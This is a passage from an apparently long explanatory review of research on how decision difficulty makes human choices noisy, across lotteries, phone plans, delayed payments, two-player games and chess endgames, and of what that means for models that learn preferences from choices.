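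Using the index this way assumes that whatever makes it hard to compare average payouts also makes it hard to tell which lottery one would prefer. This doesn't require people to be indifferent to risk. The assumption is plausible because both tasks involve combining probabilities with payouts, and there is some evidence for it. In 500 ordinary lottery problems, people were less sure they had picked the option they preferred when the index was higher (a correlation of 0.49). But Enke and Graeber point out in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* that people can also feel unsure because they don't know their own tastes.

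The most important feature in the index is excess dissimilarity. To illustrate it, the table treats each lottery as 100 tickets lined up from worst to best and compares an 80% chance of $20 with two alternatives, ticket by ticket.

| | Against a 70% chance of $21 | Against a 21% chance of $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets on which the $20 lottery pays more | 10, by $20 each | 59, by $20 each |
| Tickets on which the alternative pays more | 70, by $1 each | 21, by $50 each |
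| Gap in average payout | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Dissimilarity (average difference, ignoring direction) | $2.70 | $22.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity (dissimilarity minus gap) | $1.40 | $21.00 |

The $20 lottery is better by $1.30 on average in both comparisons. Its differences from the $21 lottery are small and easy to weigh, but comparing it with the $70 lottery means weighing a large advantage on some tickets against a large disadvantage on others. Excess dissimilarity is twice the worse lottery's total advantage per ticket, so it is zero when the worse lottery has no advantages. It rises from $1.40 in the comparison with the $21 lottery to $21.00 in the comparison with the $70 lottery, which raises the error rate by about 12 percentage points according to the fitted formula.

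Here, options are easier to tell apart when their parts are more similar, because the gap in their total value stays the same. Similarity often has the opposite effect, as with the dot screens in the previous section.

### A million choices

Enke and Shubatt applied the index to about one million choices in some 11,000 problems. Most came from a dataset collected by Peterson and colleagues, in which people faced each problem five times in a row. Two of the problems show the pattern:

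- A lottery pays $18 with a 99% chance and $33 otherwise. The alternative is $25 for sure.
- A lottery pays $8 with a 75% chance and $52 otherwise. The alternative is $26 for sure.

In both problems, the lottery is worth about $7 less than the sure payment. Only 9% of people chose it in the first problem, but 42% did in the second, where excess dissimilarity is $13 instead of $0.16. A learner that assumes fixed noise would infer that people find the second lottery almost as good as $26.

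A taste for long shots may be part of the explanation, since some people may like a chance at $52. But a stable taste would not make someone choose differently when they see the same problem again. The share of people who contradicted themselves at least once in five tries rose by 35 percentage points from the lowest to the highest value of the index.

Under the softmax rule, this inconsistency would come from small value gaps. Enke and Shubatt estimated those gaps with prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice in which people feel losses more than gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. They then compared how much of the variation between problems each of the two explanations could explain.

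| Sign of a possible error | Difficulty index | Estimated value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself at least once | 30% | 3% |
| Choosing the lottery with the lower estimated value | 36% | 20% |
| Feeling unsure about the choice | 24% | 0% |

The index includes the gap in average payouts, but its correlation with inconsistency hardly changed when the researchers controlled for that gap, so the gap does not explain why the index does so well.

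The comparison is probably still biased somewhat toward difficulty. The researchers could compute the index exactly, but they had to estimate the value gaps by assuming that everyone has the same tastes, and errors in those estimates make value gaps look less important than they are. The average-payout task avoids this problem because the gap in averages is known. In that task, excess dissimilarity alone still accounted for more than three times as much of the predictable variation in errors as the gap did.

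They also put difficulty into the softmax rule by letting β vary:

β = a + b / difficulty,

where this version of the index leaves out how close the lotteries are in average payout. A fixed-noise model in which people care only about average payouts explained 46% of the variation in choice rates. Adding all the preference parameters of prospect theory raised this to 58%. Adding the single parameter b instead raised it to 60%, and using both gave 69%. With fixed noise, prospect theory predicted too many mistakes on easy problems and too few on hard ones.

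### When noise looks like risk aversion

Extra noise moves choices toward 50%, so the taste it seems to reveal depends on which options the experimenter offers. Suppose someone cares only about average payouts but chooses more noisily when a lottery's payouts are far apart (β = 0.25) than when they are close together (β = 1). Offered $10 for sure or a lottery that pays $12 on average, this person chooses the lottery 88% of the time if its payouts are close together and 62% if they are far apart. A program that assumes β = 1 in both cases estimates the value to this person of the lottery with payouts far apart at only $10.50, as if they disliked risk. If that lottery pays $8 on average, the program estimates its value at $9.50, as if they enjoyed risk.

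Enke and Shubatt found this pattern in 2,678 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, none of which involved losses. They assumed that the utility of a payout is the payout raised to the power α, so an α below 1 means risk aversion. When the lottery's average payout was higher than the sure payment, they estimated an α of 0.77, which makes a 50% chance of $20 worth about $8.10. When it was lower, they estimated an α of 1.04, which makes the same chance worth about $10.30.

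Most experiments offer lotteries that pay at least as much on average as the sure payment. Enke and Shubatt therefore suspect that published estimates exaggerate people's aversion to small risks, though they don't deny that some of this aversion is real.

The researchers found a very similar pattern when neither option was a sure payment, which counts against an explanation based on prospect theory. In that explanation, people treat the sure payment as a reference point and see anything less as a loss, so they might avoid risk when the lottery is attractive and seek it when the lottery is unattractive. Prospect theory also fitted the data better with a reference point of zero.

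They also tested whether people dislike complicated lotteries in general. People chose the complicated ones less often when they were good value but more often when they were bad value. This pattern fits noise in people's choices, because a general dislike would have made them choose complicated lotteries less often in both cases.

### Dividing the value gap by dissimilarity

The index applies only to lotteries, and its weights come from fitting many problems. Shubatt and Yang's ratio, introduced earlier for phone plans, also covers lotteries and delayed payments. Where the index subtracts the value gap from dissimilarity, the ratio divides the value gap by it. For two products x and y, with a weight w for each feature,

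ratio = |Σ w × (x − y)| / Σ |w × (x − y)|.

Advantages and disadvantages cancel in the numerator, which is the value gap, but not in the denominator. The ratio is 1 if every difference favors the same product and 0 if the advantages and disadvantages balance exactly.

In the earlier phone plan example, the ratio is 0.99 for plan B compared with A and 0.21 for plan C compared with A, although both save the customer $11.30.

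In the model, a person gets a noisy impression of which option is better, and its precision rises with the ratio r. The version that Shubatt and Yang fitted to data gives

P(better option) = (1 − κ) − (0.5 − κ) × (1 − r)^γ.

People choose at random when r is 0 and make a mistake with probability κ when r is 1, where there is no tradeoff. The parameter γ controls how quickly accuracy improves as r rises.

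In the phone plan experiment, where the cheaper plan was always correct, a straight line through the error rates falls from 32% at a ratio of 0 to 6% at a ratio of 1. That implies error rates of about 6% for plan B and 26% for plan C. A fixed-noise learner that correctly valued B's saving at $11.30 would then value C's saving at only about $4.20.

For lotteries, dissimilarity is the ticket-by-ticket difference from the earlier table, measured in utility instead of dollars. For delayed payments, it is based on the difference between the total each option has paid by each date, with less weight on later dates. A payment of $60 in 61 days is easy to compare with $40 in 60 days because the smaller payment is ahead for only one day. The comparison is harder if the larger payment is $100 in three years, since the smaller one is then ahead for nearly all of that time.

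Shubatt and Yang credit Tversky and Russo (1969) with the idea that similar options are easier to compare. Their formula belongs to a class that He and Natenzon (2024) call moderate utility models, in which choice probabilities depend on the value gap divided by some measure of distance between the options. He and Natenzon show that choice probabilities fit such a model exactly when they meet the following condition. If people choose x over y and y over z at least half the time each, they must choose x over z more often than the lower of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal.

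Under a fixed-noise model, if people choose plans B and C equally often when offered both, they must also choose B over A as often as they choose C over A, as the discussion of Luce's axiom showed. A moderate utility model allows these two rates to differ, as with the 94% for B and 74% for C implied by the errors above.

The predictions also depend on how distance is measured. A model proposed by He and Natenzon uses ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose three features count equally, and two options, scoring (4, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 3), are each compared with one that scores zero on everything. Both are better by 4, and their straight-line distances from it are 4 and 3.7. The model therefore predicts fewer mistakes on the second comparison, although only that one involves a tradeoff. Shubatt and Yang's formula gives ratios of 1 and 0.67, so it predicts more mistakes on the second. They found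 that models using other distances fit the phone plan data about as well overall but make predictions of this kind that are strongly inconsistent with the data.

### Inconsistent choices in three kinds of problem

To test the formula, Shubatt and Yang collected more than 66,000 choices, either between phone plans or between delayed payments. They took their lottery choices from Peterson and colleagues and from Enke and Shubatt. For phone plans and delayed payments, people contradicted themselves on about 5% of repeated problems when the ratio was highest and at least four times as often when it was lowest. For lotteries, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%.

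Differences in taste between people can't explain this, because the researchers compared each person's choices with their own earlier choices and assigned the problems at random. Small value gaps can't explain it for phone plans, where the gaps were known and controlling for them made no difference. The evidence is weaker for lotteries and delayed payments, where the value gaps are estimates, although the result held under several ways of estimating them.

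A model's completeness is the share of the predictable variation in choices that it captures. Random guessing is 0% complete, and a flexible benchmark, which here included a neural network, is 100% complete. Shubatt and Yang's model was 70% complete for phone plans and over 90% complete for lotteries and delayed payments. For lotteries, it explained 72% of the variation in choice rates, compared with 59% for prospect theory. For delayed payments, it explained 89%, compared with 79% for hyperbolic discounting, in which people are impatient about short delays but relatively patient about long ones.

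A very flexible model can fit almost any data, so the researchers also fitted each model to artificial data. Their model fitted the artificial lottery data worse than prospect theory did, so its better fit to real choices probably doesn't come from extra flexibility.

These figures describe the average person, but a preference learner often has to predict a particular user. A model can be 90% complete for average choice rates and still miss large differences between individuals.

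### Reversing the pattern by changing the question

In the cases described so far, difficulty made choices noisier without favoring either option. It can also bias answers when people put a value on something. Researchers often measure that value with a price list, in which a person chooses between a lottery and each of a series of sure payments. Difficulty pulls these answers toward the middle of the list, as Shubatt and Yang argued about preference reversals.

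Suppose someone cares only about average payouts and values a 10% chance of $27 using a list of amounts from $0 to $27. The right answer is $2.70. If difficulty pulls the answer one-fifth of the way to the middle of the list, they say $4.86, as if the chance were 18%. They seem to give too much weight to a small probability, as prospect theory predicts.

An experimenter could also reverse the question and ask people what chance of $27 would be as good as $2.70 for sure. The right answer is 10%. If difficulty again pulls their answer one-fifth of the way to 50%, they say 18%. They then appear to value an 18% chance of $27 at only $2.70, which gives too little weight to a small probability.

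In an experiment with 302 people, apparent biases reversed depending on how the question was asked. People seemed to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones when they said how much money a lottery was worth, but they did the opposite when they said what chance of winning a prize was worth a given sum. Their answers about delayed payments also reversed. When people said what a delayed payment was worth today, they showed strong hyperbolic discounting. When they instead said how long a delay would make a larger payment equal to a smaller one today, they were relatively patient about short delays and impatient about long ones.

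Changing the question also removed the preference reversal described earlier, in which people chose the safer of two lotteries but put a higher price on the riskier one. In an experiment with such lotteries, some of the 151 participants valued each lottery by stating an equivalent chance of winning $24 instead of a price. They valued the safer lotteries more highly, in line with the group's choices. A similar experiment with delayed payments gave the same result.

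People's reported uncertainty partly supports the explanation. They were 56% less sure of their answers for risky lotteries than for safe ones when they answered with amounts of money, but 16% more sure when they answered with probabilities. For delayed payments, the difference was clear only when people answered with lengths of delay.

A program cannot correct for this pull just by lowering β, because a lower β makes answers more scattered without moving them toward the middle of the list. It would have to take into account the question and the range of answers the person saw. Some of the pattern may still be a real preference, because people's direct choices between delayed payments also showed some hyperbolic discounting, though less than their valuations did.

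### Lotteries without risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to separate difficulty from attitudes to risk by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 10 boxes containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which in this example is $2.50 for certain.

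On average, participants valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries, overvaluing them when few boxes held money and undervaluing them when most did. Those who did this more with mirrors also did it more with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in valuing complicated objects. If so, a program that tried to learn people's attitudes to risk from such valuations would mostly learn about their mistakes in arithmetic.

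Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, announced a critical reanalysis with Banki, Simonsohn and Walatka. They found that 75% of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, or made a similar error, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

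Simonsohn argues that confused people answer carelessly, and that their answers then resemble what prospect theory predicts. On a list that runs up to $25, most careless answers are too high for something worth $2.50 and too low for something worth $22.50. Shubatt and Yang describe the same pull toward the middle but attribute it to difficult tradeoffs instead of carelessness.

Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they went through them. He also objects to the critics' use of medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the median valuation of a mirror was about right, but the mean was still wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, as were about three-quarters of the incorrect valuations. Valuations of mirrors and lotteries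 also remained correlated.

Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2* responded by defending medians. The critics' revised comment, which Wu posted in July 2025, also attributes the correlation to noise.

Neither of Oprea's findings about the error-free group rules out carelessness. Most of a list from $0 to $25 is above $2.50, so careless answers would also go mostly in the direction prospect theory predicts. Someone who is careless about mirrors is probably careless about lotteries too, which would produce the correlation.

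Direct choices are a better test than price lists, because careless answers move the share choosing each option toward 50% instead of moving valuations toward the middle of the list. Data Colada describes an experiment by Wu in which people choosing between lotteries took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones. The pattern did not appear when the options were mirrors, which pay a lottery's expected value with certainty. This suggests that at least part of the pattern in lotteries reflects how people feel about risk.

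Another critique, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, blames the way participants had to state their values. It reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25, and that the rest valued mirrors much closer to their true worth.

A more general weakness of Oprea's method is that a pattern can be a mistake in one task and a preference in another. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying mistaken choices between lotteries: testing people for specific misconceptions, asking how confident they are, and looking for the same pattern in a related task where it is clearly a mistake. The three methods classified different choices as mistakes and implied conflicting attitudes to risk.

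### Switching on purpose

Much of the evidence in this section treats inconsistency as a sign of error, but people may also vary their choices deliberately. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) had 109 students choose between lotteries in ten pairs. Each pair appeared four times among the others and later three times in a row, so that the repetition was obvious. In three of the pairs, one lottery dominated the other. The researchers had labeled the other seven easy or hard based on how long people in a pilot study took to choose and how much they disagreed.

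Students departed from their first choice on 34% of easy trials and 38% of hard ones when the repetitions were spread out, and on 20% and 27% when they were consecutive. After accounting for other features of the lotteries and the students, the researchers found no significant effect of the difficulty label. Students switched more when the average payout, the chance of winning nothing and the chance of the top prize did not all favor the same lottery. Manghi and colleagues conclude that people switch deliberately, for instance to try occasionally for the top prize.

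This is weak evidence against an effect of difficulty, because the labels "easy" and "hard" don't measure difficulty as the other studies define it. One hard pair is just an easy pair with 10 units added to every payout, so both have the same gap in average payout and the same excess dissimilarity. Across all seven pairs, excess dissimilarity ranges from 2.5 to 5 for the easy ones and from 2.5 to 7.5 for the hard ones, so the groups overlap heavily. Conflict between features, which did predict switching, is close to what Shubatt and Yang mean by a difficult tradeoff.

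Seven pairs are also too few to separate these explanations. The gap in average payout had no detectable effect on switching in one version of the analysis and a clear effect in another.

Still, students kept switching when they could see that the problem was the same, and some may have done so deliberately. Deliberate switching could also explain some of the inconsistency in Peterson and colleagues' dataset, where people saw each problem several times in a row. It is a much less likely explanation for the errors on phone plans and average payouts, where switching to the wrong answer could only cost people money.

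## Experiments on two-player games

In a two-player game, the value of an option depends on what the other player does. Even if an observer knows the payoffs and the players care only about money, the gap in value between options depends on what each player expects of the other. This makes it harder to isolate difficulty in games than in puzzles or choices between phone plans.

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 93,460 decisions in games with two options for each player. Of 4,900 people recruited online, 4,673 finished, and each person played 20 games against randomly drawn strangers. Each of the 1,208 games has two roles, which makes 2,416 problems with about 39 choices per problem. Participants saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from experience. The stakes were small, since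 a point was worth one cent and only one of the 20 games counted toward the bonus.

### A simple game and a difficult one

The difficult game below is Zhu and colleagues' example of what participants saw. The simple game is invented to match it. In each cell, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Simple game, other picks C | Simple game, other picks D | Difficult game, other picks C | Difficult game, other picks D |
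|---|---|---|---|---|
| You pick A | 26, 7 | 21, 2 | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| You pick B | 27, 20 | 22, 2 | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

In both games, A earns an average of 23.5 points and B earns 24.5 against someone who picks C or D at random. In the simple game, B earns 1 point more than A whatever the other player does. In the difficult game, B earns 17 more than A if the other player picks C and 15 less if they pick D, so you have to weigh the gain against the loss or predict their choice. They will probably pick C, which never earns them less than D.

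If people expect the other player to choose at random, the value gap is 1 in both games, and a fixed-noise model with β = 0.2 predicts that 55% will pick B in each. If people are sure that the other player will pick C, the gap in the difficult game is 17, and the same model predicts that 97% will pick B in the difficult game and 55% in the simple one. A fixed-noise model can therefore predict fewer mistakes in the difficult game, depending on what people expect.

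### Letting the noise vary by game

The baseline model combines limited reasoning about the opponent, risk aversion and the softmax rule. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, and a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent. Risk aversion makes each extra point worth less than the one before. The utility of x points is (1 − exp(−c × x)) / c, where a larger c means more risk aversion. The softmax rule is applied to the expected utility of each option. A level-1 player with c = 0.05 would find A and B almost equally good in the difficult game, but would still prefer B in the simple one.

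Some versions add a fourth part, belief noise, which lets people expect their opponents to be more or less noisy than they are themselves.

Zhu and colleagues first fitted these models with the same parameters for every game. They then replaced some of the parameters with neural networks that compute a separate value for each game from its eight payoffs. For example, a network might give the simple game a high β and the difficult one a low β. They tested every model on games left out of the fitting, and measured completeness against a network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs. The figures in the table are the published ones, except the 94%, which comes from the supplement to Zhu and colleagues' 2024 version.

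| Model | What varies by game | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 22% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | Nothing | 82% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | β | 91% |
| Level 2 with risk aversion and belief noise | Nothing | 86% |
| Level 2 with risk aversion and belief noise | β | 94% |
| Level 2 with risk aversion and belief noise | β and the noise people expect of opponents | 96% |
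| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 with risk aversion and belief noise | Both of these and the mix of levels | 97% |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player could gain by changing only their own. It predicts poorly because people often don't reason far enough to reach it, and because it assumes they make no errors. In the 2024 version, its squared error was nearly twice that of predicting 50% in every game, so its completeness score uses a different measure of fit.

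The jump from 82% to 96% overstates the effect of varying the noise, because the two models also differ in depth of reasoning and belief noise. With everything else fixed, letting β vary raises completeness from 86% to 94%. Letting expected noise vary as well adds 2 percentage points, and varying the depth of reasoning adds only 1 more.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the game affects how well people respond to what they expect more than how well they predict their opponents. Part of their evidence is weak. When only the expected noise varied, completeness was 74%, compared with 86% for the fixed model. A network could have matched the fixed model by giving the same answer for every game, so the low score probably reflects a problem with training or overfitting.

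### The game difficulty index

To find out what makes a game noisy, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that predict the network's β. They put the features on a common scale and used a regression that drops weak predictors. The result is an index that anyone can compute from the payoffs, where a higher score means more noise. Five of its seven features are easy to compare across the two example games:

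| Feature | Weight in the index | Simple game | Difficult game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your highest payoff minus the other player's highest | 0.85 | 7 | 14 |
| An equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 | Yes | No |
| Variance of your payoffs within each option | 0.40 | 6 | 66 |
| Your highest payoff | 0.30 | 27 | 34 |
| Excess dissimilarity of your payoffs | 0.28 | 0 | 15 |

Another feature, with a weight of 0.38, counts the steps of reasoning about the opponent before a player's best choice stops changing. The last feature measures how asymmetric the payoffs are and has a weight close to zero.

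Excess dissimilarity, the measure from the lottery experiments, and the number of reasoning steps both describe work that a player has to do. It is less clear why the index's first feature should measure difficulty. Its formula keeps the sign, so in the difficult game it is 14 for you and −14 for the other player. The index therefore treats a game as noisier for whoever could win more. Their choices may be noisier because they are sometimes willing to give up points, or because people respond less to each point when the payoffs are large, but neither reason concerns difficulty.

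In the published paper, Zhu and colleagues name three key factors: an equilibrium that is best for both players, excess dissimilarity and the number of reasoning steps. They don't list the payoff difference as a key factor, although it has the largest weight in the index. The whole index explains only 33% of the variation in the network's β, which leaves most of what the network learned about noise unexplained.

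The researchers also checked the index against other signs of difficulty. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index (correlation 0.21). In a preregistered follow-up, 1,008 new participants played 500 new games and said how certain they were that each choice was their best one. The index correlated with both response times (0.23) and uncertainty (0.24).

These correlations account for only about 4% to 6% of the variation between games. The true relationships may be stronger, since averages from a few dozen people per game are imprecise. But the correlations don't adjust for the value gap, and people also tend to slow down and feel unsure when that gap is small.

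Comparing games with similar gaps in expected utility is more useful. Among these, choices were closer to 50% in games with high scores than in games with low ones, and the follow-up gave the same result. The models with varying noise also predicted the new games better. The level-2 model explained 81% of the variation in choice rates with fixed parameters and 89% when both kinds of noise varied. These results are good evidence that no single β fits every game, at least in models of this kind, but they don't show that difficulty is the reason.

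### Beliefs and generosity

A separate β for each game can fit almost any choice rate between two options, so it can also make up for other mistakes in the model.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of people pick B in the difficult game. If they expect a random opponent, the value gap is 1 and β is 1.39. If they think there is a 90% chance the other player will pick C, the gap is 0.9 × 17 − 0.1 × 15 = 13.8 and β is 0.10. A researcher who assumes the wrong expectation can misestimate β by a factor of 14 and still predict the choices perfectly. The comparison of games with similar gaps also has this weakness, because Zhu and colleagues calculated the gaps as if everyone expected a random opponent.

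Testing on new games doesn't solve the problem, because players' expectations also depend on the payoffs. A network can therefore learn in which games the model misestimates those expectations and adjust β in those games.

Letting β vary raises completeness by 9 points for the level-1 model and by 8 points for the level-2 model with belief noise, which describes beliefs in more detail and fits better to begin with. This is some evidence that wrong beliefs are not the whole explanation. If a varying β only made up for wrong beliefs, it should help the second model much less than the first.

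The same argument doesn't rule out generosity, because all of these models assume that people don't care about the other player's payoff. In the difficult game, picking A gives the other player 20 or 7 points, while picking B gives them 2. Someone who expects the other player to choose at random, and who values that player's points a tenth as much as their own, would slightly prefer A. A model that assumes selfish players would count that choice as a mistake.

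Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026), in *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, found signs of such motives in an experiment where each participant played all 78 two-by-two games in which each player's payoffs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Most choices fit a risk-averse version of level-k reasoning. People tended to depart from it when it led to an outcome that was neither fair nor efficient, and they then often chose the option that could lead to a nearly equal split.

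The Prisoner's Dilemma is the clearest case. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates gets 3 or 1, and a player who defects gets 4 or 2. Defecting earns 1 point more whatever the other player does, so the value gap for a selfish player doesn't depend on beliefs about the other player's choice, and excess dissimilarity is zero. Choosing the more profitable option is as easy as in the simple game above. Yet Moore and colleagues found that people behaved differently in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma than in most other games where both players have an option that is always better for them. They attribute the difference to concern for fairness and efficiency.

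A model of selfish players could match this behavior by lowering β for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A preference learner that did so would make the opposite mistake from misattribution by treating cooperation as an error when people may have chosen it deliberately.

Moore and colleagues also criticize experiments that generate payoffs at random, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, because they rarely produce games with an outcome that pays both players exactly the same. Generosity may therefore have affected Zhu and colleagues' estimates less than it would in the games researchers usually study, but the estimates may not apply to those games.

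### Tests of the difficulty explanation

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, used Moore and colleagues' data to compare people with language models. They adapted the difficulty index to these games by averaging four features, including the number of reasoning steps and the conflict between the players' interests. They also used game theory to define a "canonical" action for each game, such as the action that is better whatever the other player does or the one played in the only equilibrium.

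People chose the canonical action less often in more complex games, with a correlation of −0.44. But that action's advantage against a random opponent also tended to be smaller in those games. When Ferraz and colleagues adjusted for that advantage, the apparent effect of complexity on human choices disappeared, and the correlation became +0.17 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.32).

This is a reason not to infer an effect of difficulty from error rates alone. It isn't strong evidence against difficulty-dependent noise, because the adjusted correlation could miss such noise. Noise moves choices toward 50%, so people choose the canonical action less often when their own payoffs favor it and more often when they don't, and these two effects can cancel. The adapted index also leaves out excess dissimilarity, and payoffs from 1 to 4 require little arithmetic.

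Ferraz and colleagues' data also suggest that the simplest model leaves out something other than noise. When both actions paid the same on average against a random opponent, their fitted curve implies that people chose the canonical action about 61% of the time. A selfish, risk-neutral level-1 player would choose it 50% of the time for any β, so changing the noise level could not explain the difference.

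A related problem arose with GameNet, a neural network that predicts choices in games. Its first part was meant to describe players who don't reason about their opponents, and later layers added that reasoning. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) proved in *ElementaryNet* that the first part was flexible enough to imitate a player who predicts the opponent's choice and responds to it. Earlier researchers had found that GameNet predicted best without the later layers, but this doesn't show that reasoning about opponents is unimportant.

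They replaced it with a network that provably cannot do this, because it combines the two players' payoffs for each outcome into a single number before processing them further. The new model predicted about as well as GameNet when it included the reasoning layers and significantly worse without them, which showed that the reasoning did matter.

Researchers could restrict the noise network in a similar way by giving it only a player's own payoffs. It could then set a lower β when the player's own tradeoffs are hard, but it would have no direct information about the other player's payoffs. If most of the improvement in completeness remained, generosity and wrong beliefs would be much less likely explanations. If the improvement disappeared, the cause would still be uncertain, because the other player's payoffs also affect how hard it is to predict what that player will do.

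## Chess endgames as a record of real decisions

Chess endgames partly avoid the problem of not knowing what players expect, because computers have worked out how every position with only a few pieces ends if both sides play perfectly. Players also care about these games for their own reasons, so researchers can study millions of mistakes made outside the laboratory.

### Positions with a known answer

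An endgame table lists, for each position, whether the player to move will win, draw or lose under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards from every position in which a player is checkmated. It finds the positions in which the opponent can deliver one of those checkmates in one move, then the positions in which every legal move leads to one of those, and so on. When the program can find no more wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws.

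The studies below use tables for positions with six or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns. Tables now cover seven pieces and some positions with eight, but according to Lichess' *Op1*, complete eight-piece tables are unlikely any time soon.

Ordinary chess programs play far better than any human, but their scores are estimates. A program may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, so a lower score does not prove that a move was a mistake. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) therefore used endgame tables in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They call a move a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

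Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, give an example in which White has 23 legal moves:

| Result under perfect play | Number of moves | Moves until checkmate |
|---|---|---|
| White wins | 3 | 19, 21 and 47 |
| Draw | 10 | – |
| White loses | 10 | 28 to 34 |

The last column is the depth to mate, which is the number of moves by both players until checkmate if the winner finishes as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. The three winning moves have the same value under perfect play, and the other 20 are blunders.

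### Counting the blunders

Anderson and colleagues collected 24.6 million positions from an online server for amateurs and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's best players. They left out positions that were already lost, since nobody can blunder in those.

Their main measure is blunder potential, b/n, where n is the number of legal moves and b is the number of blunders among them. It is the chance that a player moving at random would blunder. In the example above, it is 20/23, or 0.87.

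Blunder potential (b/n) affected the error rate more than skill did. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 did when the stronger players faced positions where b/n was 0.2 higher. The rating formula gives a player an expected score of 97% against an opponent rated 600 points lower. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when b/n was 0.9 than players rated 1200 did when it was 0.3.

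The time remaining also made less difference than b/n. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left in the game blundered less often at a b/n of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left at a b/n of 0.8.

The researchers then tried to predict whether a player would blunder, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information used | Accuracy |
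|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Everything | 75% |

In a related test, 720 chess players looked at pairs of positions and judged in which one the original player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the statistical model on the same kind of question. Asking people which problems are difficult may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring difficulty.

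### What fixed noise already predicts

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a decision predicts errors better than the player's skill or the time available. But their measure of difficulty, b/n, is the fraction of possible moves that are blunders, which is different from how hard it is to tell which moves are good. A model with a fixed amount of noise in players' choices also predicts more mistakes when more of the options are bad.

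Their own formula shows this. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular non-blunder as any particular blunder. Then

P(blunder) = b / (c × (n − b) + b).

The best fit is a c of about 15 for amateurs and 100 for top players. This is the softmax rule with only two values, one for all non-blunders and a lower one for all blunders. The number c equals exp(β × value gap), so β times the gap is 2.7 for amateurs and 4.6 for top players, whatever the position. The formula gives these blunder rates:

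| Blunder potential (b/n) | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

A model with fixed noise therefore predicts that top players blunder more at 0.9 than amateurs do at 0.3. It can also explain why a rise of 0.2 outweighs 600 rating points. Going from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of a blunder by 2.25, which is more than the effect of any skill difference that raises c by a smaller factor. This shows that skill helps surprisingly little on a single move, but it doesn't show that noise depends on difficulty.

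The formula also fits the shape of the real curves well, which suggests that c doesn't change much with b/n. Salant and Spenkuch found something similar in a larger dataset. When they held the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves fixed, adding moves had almost no effect on mistakes.

### Positions with the same number of blunders

A better test compares positions with the same b and n. If their value gaps are also the same, a fixed-noise model predicts the same blunder rate in all of them.

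Anderson and colleagues made this comparison using the opponent's possible replies. A blunder is hard to punish, and probably also hard to recognize, when most of the opponent's replies would be blunders too. With b and n fixed, measures of this kind predicted blunders with an average accuracy of 70%. In positions with only one correct move, players blundered more often when the blunders were harder to punish.

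This is evidence against fixed noise, but the value gaps may also differ. A blunder does less harm in practice if the opponent is unlikely to punish it, and some blunders lose the game while others only turn a win into a draw. Salant and Spenkuch (2022) estimate that replacing one losing move with a drawing one raises the mistake rate by 0.84 percentage points, from an average of about 6%. The softmax rule predicts an increase, because a draw is closer in value to a win than a loss is.

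Neither explanation accounts for the finding that, in positions where only one move is a blunder, players made that move less often when it was harder to punish. Anderson and colleagues leave this question open.

Comparing players in the same position avoids most of these problems. Some positions occurred thousands of times in the amateur games. In several of them, stronger players blundered about as often as weaker ones, and in several others they blundered more often. If each player's β were constant across positions, and stronger players had a higher β, they would blunder less in every position.

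The stronger players were probably not taking a deliberate risk. In Anderson and colleagues' examples, the player could force a win and could not lose, so the player had nothing to gain by giving up the win. Perhaps stronger players had learned a rule that usually works but fails in these positions, but the data don't show what they were thinking.

Skill still helped on average. In 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, a player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. Players who took longer over a move also blundered more often, even in the same position, so the extra time was probably a sign that the player was unsure.

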